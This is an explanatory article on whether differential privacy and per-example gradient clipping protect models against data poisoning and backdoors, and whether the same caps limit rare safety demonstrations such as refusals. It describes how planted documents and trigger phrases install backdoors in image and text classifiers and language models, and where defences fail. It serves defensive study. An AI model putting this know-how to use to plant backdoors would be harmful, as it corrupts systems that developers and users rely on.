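# Does limiting the influence of each training example stop data poisoning, and does it also suppress rare safety lessons?

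## What it means to limit the influence of one training example

In a data poisoning attack, someone plants or alters a few training examples to make the finished machine-learning model behave as they want. Many defences search for the bad examples and remove them. Others leave the data alone and change the training method so that no single example can change the model much, whatever it contains. Any training method that does this is an influence limit. The best-known is differential privacy (DP), which researchers first developed to protect individuals in databases such as hospital records. Some other methods cap influence by simpler means, or have models trained on separate parts of the data vote.

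Suppose a developer trains a language model on ten million documents. An attacker planted forty of them, and the developer's safety staff wrote another forty that show an assistant refusing to help with a nerve agent. Nothing else in the collection resembles the safety documents. Both groups are tiny and look unusual compared with the rest of the data. No label tells the training algorithm which group a document belongs to, so a cap on each document's influence applies to all eighty. The question is whether a cap tight enough to stop the attack also keeps the model from learning to refuse.

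### Poisoned examples, backdoors and safety demonstrations

An attacker can plant documents in a training set without breaking into any system. Developers gather much of their data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how an outsider can put corrupted data online and wait for bots to collect it. A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has planted or altered.

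Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its developer will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea to a 2017 attack on image classifiers, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to connect the patch with the new label, and afterwards it misclassified any image that carried the patch. In a language model, the trigger might be an odd phrase that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. If the model answers 80 of 100 harmful requests containing the phrase, the rate is 80%.

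A safety demonstration is a training example that shows the wanted response, such as a refusal, to a dangerous situation. It is structurally similar to a backdoor example, since both tie an unusual kind of input to a response that the rest of the data does not teach. NIST reports a research finding that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless one assumes something about the attack. An influence limit does not depend on any such assumption, which makes it hard for an attacker to dodge but also means it applies to good examples too.

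### The guarantee for one example

Training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models on different runs, and it makes sense to ask how probable a given kind of model is. DP limits how much one example can shift that probability. Let $M$ be the training method, $D$ and $D'$ two training sets that differ in a single example, and $S$ any collection of possible finished models. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition, under which $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every $S$,

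$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Adding, removing or changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, give or take a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means less influence per example. If ε and δ are both 0, the data has no effect on the model, so poisoning can't work, but the model also learns nothing.

Suppose $S$ is the set of models that obey the attacker's trigger, and that training without one particular planted document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model in $S$. Including the document raises that chance to at most about 1.1 in 1,000 at ε = 0.1, and about 2.7 in 1,000 at ε = 1 (ignoring δ). At ε = 10 the multiplier is about 22,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. The same arithmetic applies if $S$ is instead the set of models that refuse to help with a nerve agent, so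 at ε = 1 one safety demonstration can raise the chance of producing such a model from 1 in 1,000 to at most about 2.7 in 1,000.

*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) repeats the usual advice to keep δ (delta) far below one divided by the number of examples. An algorithm could expose each record outright with probability δ and still satisfy the definition, so in the worst case a dataset of $n$ records could expect δ × $n$ exposures. For poisoning, δ is roughly the largest probability with which the cap may fail.

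An ε that is good enough for privacy may not be good enough against poisoning. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for anonymising training data, partly because models trained at such values hold up well against known privacy attacks. In the example above, ε = 10 gave no guarantee against even one planted document, though the model might still resist it. Values of ε from different studies are also not always directly comparable, because some definitions let neighbouring datasets differ by a swapped example and others only by an added or removed one. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so a guarantee that covers swaps is roughly twice as strong as one with the same ε that covers only additions and removals. An attacker may make either kind of change. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) assumes an attacker who can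 add, delete or alter items and who knows everything about the data and the training method except the random noise.

### What counts as one example

The guarantee depends on the unit of protection, which is whatever counts as a single example. This could be a sequence of text, a document, or everything from one contributor, and the same ε gives a very different guarantee in each case.

In Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters trained with DP from the start, the unit can differ greatly from what a reader would call an example. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for sequences of 1,024 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training pipeline split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats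 repeated sequences as separate units. A planted page of 5,000 tokens would therefore spread over at least five units, and seven copies of it over about thirty-five. A planted paragraph might share one sequence, and therefore one cap, with several harmless documents.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, the blog post that announced the model, that in practice the model essentially cannot supply a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. The same reasoning applies to backdoors, so an attacker's obvious response is to plant more documents. DP still bounds the joint effect of several examples, a property called group privacy, but the bound loosens quickly as the number of examples grows.

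Limiting each contributor's influence, rather than each document's, would make a hundred documents from one account share one limit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, suggests either keeping one text per user or allowing several and adjusting the privacy calculation. Both methods require records of who wrote each text, which a scrape of the open web mostly lacks, and an attacker with a hundred accounts would still count as a hundred contributors. If the developer's safety staff count as one contributor, all the refusals they write must also share one limit, which can restrict the safety demonstrations more than the attack.

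### Gradients and the training step

The definition sets a requirement but does not specify how to meet it. The usual method is to limit how much each example contributes at each training step.

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which Abadi and colleagues describe as the penalty for mismatching the training data. Each example has a gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss on that example would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Moving the parameters in the opposite direction lowers that loss, so an ordinary training step averages the gradients of a random batch of examples and moves the parameters a small distance against the average. The direction of an example's gradient determines which way the example pushes the parameters, and its length determines how strongly.

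Unfamiliar examples tend to produce large gradients. When a language model predicts the next token, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that it gave to the correct one. The derivative of this loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token is $p - 1$, and its size is the strength of the error signal. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.95, the signal has size 0.05. If it gave 0.01, the signal has size 0.99, about twenty times as large. This signal passes back through the network and scales the gradient of every parameter. The gradient's length also depends on other things, including the network's internal activations and the averaging over a long sequence, so an unfamiliar example doesn't always produce a larger gradient. A model that has mostly seen questions followed by answers will give a low probability to the opening words of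 a refusal, and also to most strange responses that an attacker wants after a trigger.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, changes the ordinary step in two places. In the version that Abadi and colleagues set out, one step goes like this:

1. Draw a random batch, giving each example in the training set the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example separately.
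3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$ down to length $C$, and leave shorter ones alone. This is per-example clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise, and divide by the intended batch size $L$.
5. Move the parameters a small distance against the result.

Written out, the clipping rule and the noisy average are

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert / C)}, \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big),$$

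where $\lVert g_i\rVert$ is the length of the gradient and σ sets the amount of noise relative to the limit.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and $C = 1$. An unfamiliar example has the gradient (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so clipping divides it by 5, giving (0.6, 0.8). This keeps the direction the same but reduces the example's influence by 80%. A familiar example with the gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, which is under the limit, so clipping doesn't change it. The unfamiliar example had ten times as much influence as the familiar one before clipping, and has twice as much afterwards. The calculation is the same whether (3, 4) came from a planted document or from a refusal.

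Clipping thus takes away an advantage that rare examples have in ordinary training, where a few examples with large gradients can make up for their small number. The choice of $C$ determines how much of this advantage is lost. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) points out that a large share of gradients will exceed the limit if it is too low. In the extreme, every gradient is clipped to the same size, and the outcome depends on how many examples push in each direction. A limit that is too high clips few gradients, and the noise grows in proportion to $C$.

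Clipping limits an example's pull at each step, but an example that comes up repeatedly can pull in the same direction every time, which an attacker could exploit. Clipping alone also gives no finite ε. Adding noise makes it harder to tell whether a particular example was used. VaultGemma's training used σ ≈ 0.61, so the strongest possible pull from one sequence was about 1.6 times the typical size of the noise in that direction, in a batch of roughly 518,000 sequences. Random sampling hides the example further, since most steps do not include it.

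Each step weakens the guarantee, and privacy accounting adds up the total effect, ε. The total depends partly on the accounting method. For the same training run of 10,000 steps, each sampling 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 9.34 with the best earlier method and ε ≈ 1.26 with their own. Epsilon is therefore a proven upper limit on an example's influence, and the actual influence may be well below it.

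### Clipping the whole batch is something else

Developers of language models commonly clip gradients to keep training stable, but this does not limit the influence of each example. Ordinary training usually averages the gradients over the whole batch first, then shrinks the result if it is too long. Abadi and colleagues remark that clipping after averaging usually suffices when privacy is not the aim.

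Suppose a batch contains nine ordinary examples, each with the gradient (0.1, 0), and one planted example with the gradient (0, 50). The average is (0.09, 5), with a length of about 5. Clipping this average to length 1 gives roughly (0.018, 1), which still points almost exactly in the planted example's direction, because clipping has reduced the ordinary and planted contributions alike by about four fifths. Per-example clipping with the same limit reduces the planted gradient to (0, 1) before averaging and leaves the ordinary ones unchanged, so the average is (0.09, 0.1). The planted example now contributes about as much as the other nine together. That is still a large influence for one example in ten, but it is capped, and the cap would be small in a batch of half a million.

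Per-example clipping has not become the default partly because it is slow. Standard software computes the gradient of a whole batch at once, without producing a gradient for each example, and Ponomareva and colleagues describe computing these per-example gradients as the slowest part of DP-SGD. With efficient code, they put the whole method at around 1.5 times the running time of ordinary training, but naive implementations can be slower by orders of magnitude.

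## The mathematical guarantee against a few poisoned examples

Ignoring δ for now, a single change to the training set can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and group privacy extends this bound to $e^{k\varepsilon}$ for $k$ changes. An October 2017 blog post, *Differential privacy and data poisoning*, used this bound to suggest differential privacy as a defence against poisoning. Ma and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem, then attacked private learners to compare the theorem with practice.

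### A bound on the attacker's progress

Ma and colleagues let the attacker make at most $k$ changes to the training set. A cost function $C$ assigns each possible trained model a number, which is lower the closer the model comes to the attacker's aim. If the aim is one particular model, $C$ could be the squared distance between that model's parameters and the trained model's. If the aim is to get certain patients misdiagnosed, $C$ could be the trained model's loss on those patients, with the wrong diagnoses as labels. Because training is random, the attacker can only try to lower $J$, the average of $C$ over training runs.

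Let $D$ be the clean training set and $\tilde D$ the poisoned one. For a learner that satisfies DP with δ = 0, and a cost that is never negative, Theorem 1 is

$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}\, J(D).$$

The proof changes one example at a time. Start with the clean set, alter one example to get $D_1$, alter another to get $D_2$, and so on until $D_k$ is the poisoned set. Each set differs from the one before it in a single example, so the definition of DP applies to every step. That definition concerns probabilities and $J$ is an average, but the average of a non-negative quantity is the area under its tail probabilities:

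$$J(D) = \int_0^\infty \Pr[C(M(D)) > a]\, da.$$

One change can shrink each of these probabilities by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so it can shrink the whole area by at most the same factor. After $k$ changes, the factor is at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

Turning the inequality around gives the smallest number of changes that could possibly achieve a given result. To divide the attack cost by τ, the attacker needs

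$$k \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln \tau,$$

rounded up. A tenfold cut therefore takes at least 3 examples at ε = 1, at least 24 at ε = 0.1 and at least 231 at ε = 0.01. The logarithm favours an ambitious attacker, since a hundredfold cut at ε = 0.01 takes at least 461 examples, only about twice as many as a tenfold one.

Ma and colleagues prove a matching bound for costs that are never positive, $J(\tilde D) \ge e^{k\varepsilon} J(D)$, which suits backdoors better. Let $C$ be minus the share of triggered prompts on which the model misbehaves. Then $k$ planted examples can multiply that share, averaged over training runs, by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. This holds for any trigger phrase the attacker chooses, as long as the comparison is with the clean model's rate on the same phrase.

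VaultGemma has an ε of 2 per sequence. If a clean model would misbehave on 0.1% of triggered prompts, three planted sequences could raise this rate to at most about 40%. With four, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. *Differential privacy and data poisoning* raises the same objection to its own proposal, noting that $k\varepsilon$ can't be assumed to be small because the attacker chooses the group size $k$.

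The post proposes choosing a unit of protection that takes the attacker money or effort to create, such as a user account. In the Netflix dataset, about 500,000 users gave about 100 million ratings to 20,000 films, or about 5,000 per film. If 1% of the users were malicious, they could submit as many ratings of an average film as all the honest users, and DP would not help. But limiting each user's influence would reduce the effect of a single account that gave a bad rating to every film but one, and creating thousands of accounts may be expensive. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie et al., 2022) works out this version for federated learning, where many users jointly train one model. Its theorem gives the number of adversarial users below which a particular prediction cannot change.

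### What the allowance δ costs

DP-SGD satisfies DP only with some δ above 0. To cover this case Ma and colleagues need the cost to have a maximum, $\bar C$, because an event that escapes the cap could otherwise matter without limit. The single-step bound becomes

$$J(D_i) \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\big(J(D_{i-1}) - \bar C\delta\big),$$

so each change can remove a fixed amount from the cost as well as shrink it by a factor. With δ = 0, the cost can shrink again and again but never reaches zero. With a positive δ the bound reaches zero after a finite number of changes. For example, if the attack cost starts at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem no longer excludes a complete success once the attacker controls 12 examples.

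In the other direction, Xie and colleagues write out the group guarantee for a probability that starts at $p$. After $k$ changes it is at most

$$e^{k\varepsilon}p + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta.$$

When ε is small and $k$ is large, the fraction multiplying δ is much bigger than $k$. At $k$ = 250 and ε ≈ 0.0092, it is about 973. A δ of 10⁻⁵ then adds nearly one percentage point to the bound, while VaultGemma's δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ would add almost nothing.

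### How well the attacks worked

Ma and colleagues built attacks that choose $k$ training items, then use gradient descent to change those items' features, and sometimes their labels, to reduce the average attack cost. The variant that was generally most effective first altered the whole dataset, with a penalty for each alteration, then selected the $k$ items that had changed the most as its targets.

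The attacked models were small ones: logistic regression, which sorts items into two classes, and ridge regression, which predicts a number. Their privacy came from random noise added to the training objective or to the finished model, and none used DP-SGD. On an artificial dataset of 317 points, with ε = 0.1, one attack tried to move the learned model towards a chosen target, as measured by a cost function. Poisoning 10 points left the average cost at 3.43, which Ma and colleagues do not consider a significant reduction. Poisoning all 317 lowered it to 1.20. With that many points changed, the theorem would allow the cost to fall by a factor of about $e^{31.7}$, to nearly zero.

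Attacks that could alter more examples succeeded on real data. On records of 310 orthopaedic patients, again with ε = 0.1, the attack pushed a cluster of ten abnormal cases towards a diagnosis of normal. On 1,598 red wines with ε = 1, altering 100 of them (6.3%) raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines. Neither result contradicts the theorem. With 100 changes at ε = 1, it guarantees only that the attack's cost stays at or above $e^{-100}$ of its original value, which is practically no protection.

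In all these experiments, the attacks did less damage than the theorem permits. Ma and colleagues give two possible reasons. The bound relies only on the DP property, not on how the learner works, so a particular learner may be much harder to poison. Or their attacks may have been too weak, and stronger ones would come closer to the bound. With the attacker limited to 100 poisoned points, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 narrowed the gap between the attack cost and the bound.

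A successful attack also puts a lower bound on ε, whereas the privacy accounting gives an upper bound. If $k$ planted examples raise the probability of some outcome from $p$ to $p'$, then ε (with δ = 0) must be at least $\ln(p'/p)/k$. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used poisoning attacks this way to investigate whether DP-SGD is more private in practice than its proofs guarantee.

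### The same bound applied to safety demonstrations

The proof does not require the changes to be malicious. If the developer's safety staff are treated as the "attackers" and the unsafe-answer rate as the "attack cost", Theorem 1 limits how far their demonstrations can lower that rate. Ma and colleagues do not apply the theorem this way, and the example that follows uses invented rates and takes δ as 0.

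Suppose that a clean model shows some harmful behaviour 0.1% of the time, and the developer wants a guarantee that 250 poisoned examples cannot raise this above 1%. The number is realistic, since researchers have installed a backdoor in language models with about 250 documents. The allowed rise is tenfold, so $e^{250\varepsilon}$ must not exceed 10, and

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\ln 10}{250} \approx 0.0092.$$

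VaultGemma's reported ε is more than 200 times as large.

Now suppose that without any safety demonstrations the same model would give unsafe answers to 60% of some class of dangerous requests, and the developer wants 1%. That is a sixtyfold cut. At ε ≈ 0.0092 it takes at least $\ln 60/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, which comes to 445. Dividing the two conditions makes ε cancel:

$$\frac{\text{demonstrations}}{\text{poisoned examples}} \ge \frac{\ln 60}{\ln 10} \approx 1.8.$$

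With these rates, each poisoned example the developer wants a guarantee against raises the minimum number of demonstrations by about 1.8. Changing ε cannot reduce this increase.

| Poisoned examples to withstand | Largest ε that guarantees it | Fewest demonstrations that could cut 60% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 18 |
| 40 | 0.058 | 72 |
| 250 | 0.0092 | 445 |
| 1,000 | 0.0023 | 1,779 |

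The developer in the earlier example has forty planted documents and forty refusals about nerve agents. If the developer sets ε so that the planted documents can raise the rate of a harmful behaviour at most tenfold, the refusals can also lower the unsafe rate at most tenfold, from 60% to 6%.

The proof requires an ε of 0.0092, but a model trained at ε = 1 might resist 250 planted documents without a proof. At ε = 0.0092, bringing the average rate from 60% to 1% takes at least 445 demonstrations, however well people write them. The number actually needed may be much higher, because the theorem gives only the most that a demonstration could contribute. A developer who insists on a guarantee against poisoning therefore accepts a certain limit on learning, even though a looser ε might also have protected the model. Choosing the looser ε avoids that limit, but the developer then has to rely on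 experiments for evidence that the attack fails.

The two counts also don't have to be similar in practice. Safety staff can write 5,000 demonstrations, or repeat 100 of them fifty times, and each copy counts as a separate change if the unit is a sequence or a document. The attacker may find it harder to plant more examples, though this is far from certain on the open web. The factor of 1.8 depends entirely on the chosen rates. At the same ε, cutting the unsafe rate from 60% to 10% would take at least 195 demonstrations, and cutting it to 0.1% would take at least 695. If the rest of the data already teaches the model to refuse other dangerous requests, the unsafe rate may start well below 60%, so the specialised examples would need to reduce it by less.

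### Certificates for individual predictions

Theorem 1 bounds an average and treats the learner as a black box with a single ε. Later work uses the details of DP-SGD to derive tighter guarantees for individual predictions. To certify a prediction, a developer trains many models on the same data with fresh randomness and counts how often the models predict each label. If the leading label is far enough ahead, changing any $R$ training examples could not change which label leads, and the prediction is certified for $R$ changes. If the data is already poisoned, but with at most $R$ poisoned examples, it is within $R$ changes of the clean data, so a certified prediction is the same one that the clean data would have given.

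Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, were the first to use DP this way. They improved on ordinary group privacy by directly calculating how likely a training batch is to contain any of the $R$ changed examples. They trained 1,000 models each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and 500 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For Fashion-MNIST, they reported that 52.21% of test images were both correctly classified and certified against 80 changes, compared with at most 27.23% for other methods.

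*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena and colleagues, 2026) points out that this calculation wrongly assumed $R$ examples together could change a gradient step no more than one could. Per-example clipping limits each example's contribution to length $C$, so $R$ examples in the same batch can contribute a combined length of $R \times C$. The 52.21% therefore rests on a faulty bound. A simple correction divides the noise level by $R$, which is safe but pessimistic because it treats every batch with one planted example as if it held all of them. With 80 planted images in CIFAR-10 and the paper's batch size, about 17% of batches would contain exactly one planted image and fewer than 2% would contain more.

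Their own method weights each possible number by its probability. It also replaces the single pair (ε, δ) with a privacy profile, a curve that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. Let $p_1$ be the share of training runs in which the leading label wins and $p_2$ the share for the runner-up, and let δ(ε) be the profile for $R$ changes. Rearranging the definition of DP shows that poisoning cannot push the leader's share below $e^{-\varepsilon}(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon))$. This is true for every ε, so one may pick whichever gives the highest floor. The same reasoning puts a ceiling on the runner-up, and the prediction is safe if the leader's floor lies above that ceiling:

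$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1.$$

The calculation treats each mix of additions and removals separately, which makes the bound tighter still but means checking $R$ + 1 cases.

Saxena and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a pretrained image network, noise level σ = 3, a clipping limit of 1, batches of 128 and eight passes through the data. The method gave higher certified accuracy than the earlier accounting for DP-SGD. They also observe that with so much noise and such small batches, the mechanism behaves almost like adding ordinary Gaussian noise, which allows a rough estimate of how many changes the certificate covers. If 99% of the models from repeated CIFAR-10 training runs predict the leading label and 1% predict the runner-up, the certificate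 covers about 48 changes among 50,000 images. Ordinary group privacy, applied to a single point on the same privacy curve (ε ≈ 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵), would cover about 15. More training weakens the certificate, and fifteen passes instead of eight would reduce its coverage from about 48 changes to about 35.

A backdoor attacker changes the test input as well as the training data, so a certificate for a clean test image does not cover the same image with a trigger added. Saxena and colleagues therefore add noise to the test image too and analyse training and testing as one random procedure. The resulting certificate holds when up to $R$ training examples are added or removed and the test image is shifted by up to a limited distance. In one MNIST experiment that distance was only 0.2, whereas turning a single black pixel white shifts the image by 1 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The method suits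 faint triggers better than visible patches, and there is no obvious way to measure such a distance for a trigger phrase in a prompt.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, add randomness to the data instead of the gradients. They train on random subsets with noise in the features and labels, and can certify robustness to attacks such as altering many examples slightly or a few heavily. But the guarantee assumes an attacker who replaces existing examples rather than adding new ones, so it doesn't cover planted web pages unless they take the place of other pages. The certificates also depend on training hundreds of models, which would be far too expensive for a large language model.

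Better privacy accounting does not stop the guarantee from limiting safety demonstrations, and it can increase the number of demonstrations needed for each poisoned example tolerated. The developer in the earlier example wants to hold a harmful behaviour under 1% against 250 poisoned examples. If DP-SGD behaves like Gaussian noise, as in the settings above, changes in the rate are measured by position on the normal curve instead of by logarithm. Poisoning would have to raise the rate from 0.1% to 1%, a change of 0.76 standard deviations, while safety demonstrations would have to lower it from 60% to 1%, a change of 2.58, or about 3.4 times as much. The developer could add less noise and still have the guarantee against poisoning, but at that noise level the safety demonstrations would have to number at least 845, compared with 445 under Theorem 1.

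## Clipping and noise tested against poisoned training sets

A developer who finds the theorem's ε too strict can choose a looser one and test whether attacks still succeed. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, ran DP-SGD without tracking ε. They chose the clipping limit and the noise for their effect on attacks, even where the resulting privacy guarantee was meaningless.

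### Longer gradients in a different direction

They based their case for clipping on the average gradients of poisoned and clean images, which they measured in models trained on Fashion-MNIST. They used two kinds of poisoned image. For one, they overlaid a coat on a dress and kept the label "dress", which contradicts what a model learns from the clean images. For the other, they put a white square in the corner of a picture and labelled it "coat", as in a standard backdoor attack. They compared the average gradients by length and by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

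The poisoned gradients were larger than the clean ones and pointed in different directions. The difference in size was greater when the model had learned the clean data before it was trained on the poison, because the clean images then produced only small gradients. Gradients from the overlaid images conflicted with those from the clean images throughout training. Gradients from the images with the white square were distinct at first, but they were also small by the end because the model had learned the patch while retaining most of its earlier learning. Clipping therefore affects a backdoor mostly early in training.

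Hong and colleagues did not measure safety demonstrations, but an unfamiliar refusal would probably also produce long gradients at first.

### One poisoned example

The first targeted attack tested uses a single poisoned example while the developer retrains an existing model. The attacker has complete knowledge of the model and wants it to misclassify a specific test item. The poisoned example looks ordinary and has a correct label, so a human checker would be unlikely to remove it. For each of 100 targets, the attacker had up to 100 candidate examples, and the attack counted as a success if any of them worked at any point during retraining.

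To measure damage to the model, Hong and colleagues use the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy of the clean model:

$$\text{relative accuracy drop} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A fall from 80% to 60% is a relative drop of 0.25. This measure applies to both the harm done by poisoning and the performance lost by using the defence.

On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records that the model sorts into 100 customer types, clipping alone cut the attack's success from 46.58% to 9.33%, with a relative drop in accuracy below 0.1. On Fashion-MNIST, it cut success to 1.33% with a drop of 0.04. Clipping worked much less well on CIFAR-10, where it cut success from 50% to 21% but the relative drop was 0.48, enough to take a model from 60% accuracy to about 31%. Clipping with added noise reached the same success rate with a drop of 0.15. Noise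 does not normally improve accuracy, so the smaller drop probably came from combining noise with a looser clipping limit.

As expected, DP-SGD made poisoned gradients shorter relative to clean ones. For one Purchase-100 target, the ratio of their lengths averaged 7.46 under ordinary retraining, where the attack succeeded, and 1.14 under DP-SGD, where it failed.

Developers often fine-tune a model that someone else trained, so Hong and colleagues also tried using DP-SGD only for the original training or only for the retraining. Retraining an ordinary Purchase-100 model with DP-SGD cut single-poison success from 46.58% to 17.81%. Training the original model with DP-SGD and retraining it without DP-SGD gave a success rate of 16.67%. The model first trained with DP-SGD was harder to change, even though nothing limited each example's influence during retraining. It might also be harder to change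 with one or two safety demonstrations, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

### Several poisoned examples

Clipping did far less against an attacker who could add more than one example. On Purchase-100, the attack's success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping limit. Tightening the limit from 8.0 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.08 to 5.43, with a relative accuracy drop of only 0.011. Limits below 0.1 gave no further benefit.

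Clipping limits the size of each example's gradient but not their sum, so several poisoned examples in the same batch can together change the model as much as one unclipped example would. The clean examples do little to counteract this, because their gradients are small once the model has learned them.

Adding noise stopped most attacks but greatly reduced accuracy. With a clipping limit of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, the attack success rate fell to 7.14% and the average number of poisoned examples needed rose to 27.5, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy (a relative drop of 0.748). For a small neural network on the same data, the attack success rate was 0% and the relative accuracy drop was 0.612.

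A rough calculation helps explain the damage. A logistic regression that sorts records of 100 items into 100 classes has about 10,000 weights. Under DP-SGD, each weight receives noise of typical size 0.4 × 4.0 = 1.6 per step, before division by batch size. Across all the weights, the noise forms a vector of length about 160, while a single record can contribute at most 4. This noise disrupts everything the model is learning, so some of the fall in attack success may come simply from the model no longer classifying much correctly.

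Hong and colleagues point out that the noise stays the same size throughout training while clean gradients shrink. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient from the previous pass through the data, though this would remove the privacy guarantee.

### When clipping made poisoning worse

Some attackers want to lower a model's overall accuracy. Hong and colleagues tested clipping against this kind of attack on a logistic regression model that classified images as dresses or coats, using 10,800 clean images and up to 4,320 poisoned ones. When the attacker flipped labels at random, clipping reduced the relative accuracy drop from 0.028 to 0.011. Against a stronger attack from earlier research, clipping increased the drop from 0.178 to 0.217.

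The stronger attack's 4,320 images were 3,970 copies of one coat and 350 copies of two dresses. The model fitted its boundary to these few distinct images first. It then classified over 90% of the poisoned images as the attacker wanted, but under 80% of the clean ones correctly. Clipping reduces how much the strength of each example matters, so the number of examples matters more, which helps an attacker with thousands of identical copies. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, and removing duplicates would defeat this version of it.

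### Text classifiers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, extended the method to text. They planted the trigger phrase "differential privacy" in fewer than 0.5% of the training texts and gave those texts the attacker's label. Their attack success rate is the share of triggered test texts that the model puts in the attacker's class, minus the share it puts there without the trigger, so it can be slightly negative.

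The models included BERT, a pretrained language model with 109 million parameters. These are its results with clipping and no noise:

| Dataset | Poisoned examples | Clipping limit | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 100 | none | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| IMDb | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 84.8% | −0.9% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 500 | none | 95.6% | 75.0% |
| DBPedia | 500 | 10⁻⁵ | 99.2% | −0.2% |
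| TREC (short questions) | 25 | none | 95.8% | 100% |
| TREC | 25 | 10⁻⁶ | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| TREC | 25 | 10⁻⁷ | 62.0% | 16.0% |

On IMDb and DBPedia, clipping removed the backdoor with little or no loss of accuracy. The apparent gain in accuracy on DBPedia is doubtful, because runs with very light clipping also reached about 99% accuracy while the attack succeeded nearly every time. The unprotected run may just have gone badly. On TREC, no clipping limit removed the backdoor without ruining the classifier. Xu and colleagues suggest that the trigger is harder to suppress there because the questions are short, so it makes up a larger part of each one. Adding noise helped somewhat. With a clipping limit of 10⁻⁶ and a noise multiplier of 0.1, attack success fell to 30.8% and accuracy to 87.4%.

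The effect of clipping could also be abrupt. For BERT on DBPedia, tightening the limit from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ cut attack success from 99.4% to about zero, while accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 99.2%. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only accuracy, and so can't tell which limit is tight enough.

The right limit also depends on the attack. For a small convolutional network on DBPedia, a limit of 10⁻⁵ was enough to stop the fixed-phrase attack. When Xu and colleagues used the trained model to choose the trigger words, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time at that limit, and stopping it required a limit of 10⁻⁷. Tight limits also slow training. At 10⁻⁶, training took an average of 28.7 passes through the data, compared with 8.9 normally.

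Xu and colleagues acknowledge that clipping may also limit some benign examples, but they hypothesize that it affects poisoned examples disproportionately, because the model does not predict a strong link between a strange phrase and a label. Their accuracy figures support this for ordinary texts. They did not separately test benign examples that the model predicts just as poorly.

### Attacks that clipping handles badly

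Other attacks from the same period made the trade-off look worse. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images so slightly that a person would barely notice, and left the labels correct. Networks newly trained on these images misclassified a chosen image about 90% of the time. They describe strong DP as the only existing defence that could even partly mitigate the attack, but using it to reduce the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

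Filtering out the poisoned images did not work either. When 4% of the data was poisoned, an outlier filter removed 248 poisoned images and 252 clean ones, which was only slightly better than chance.

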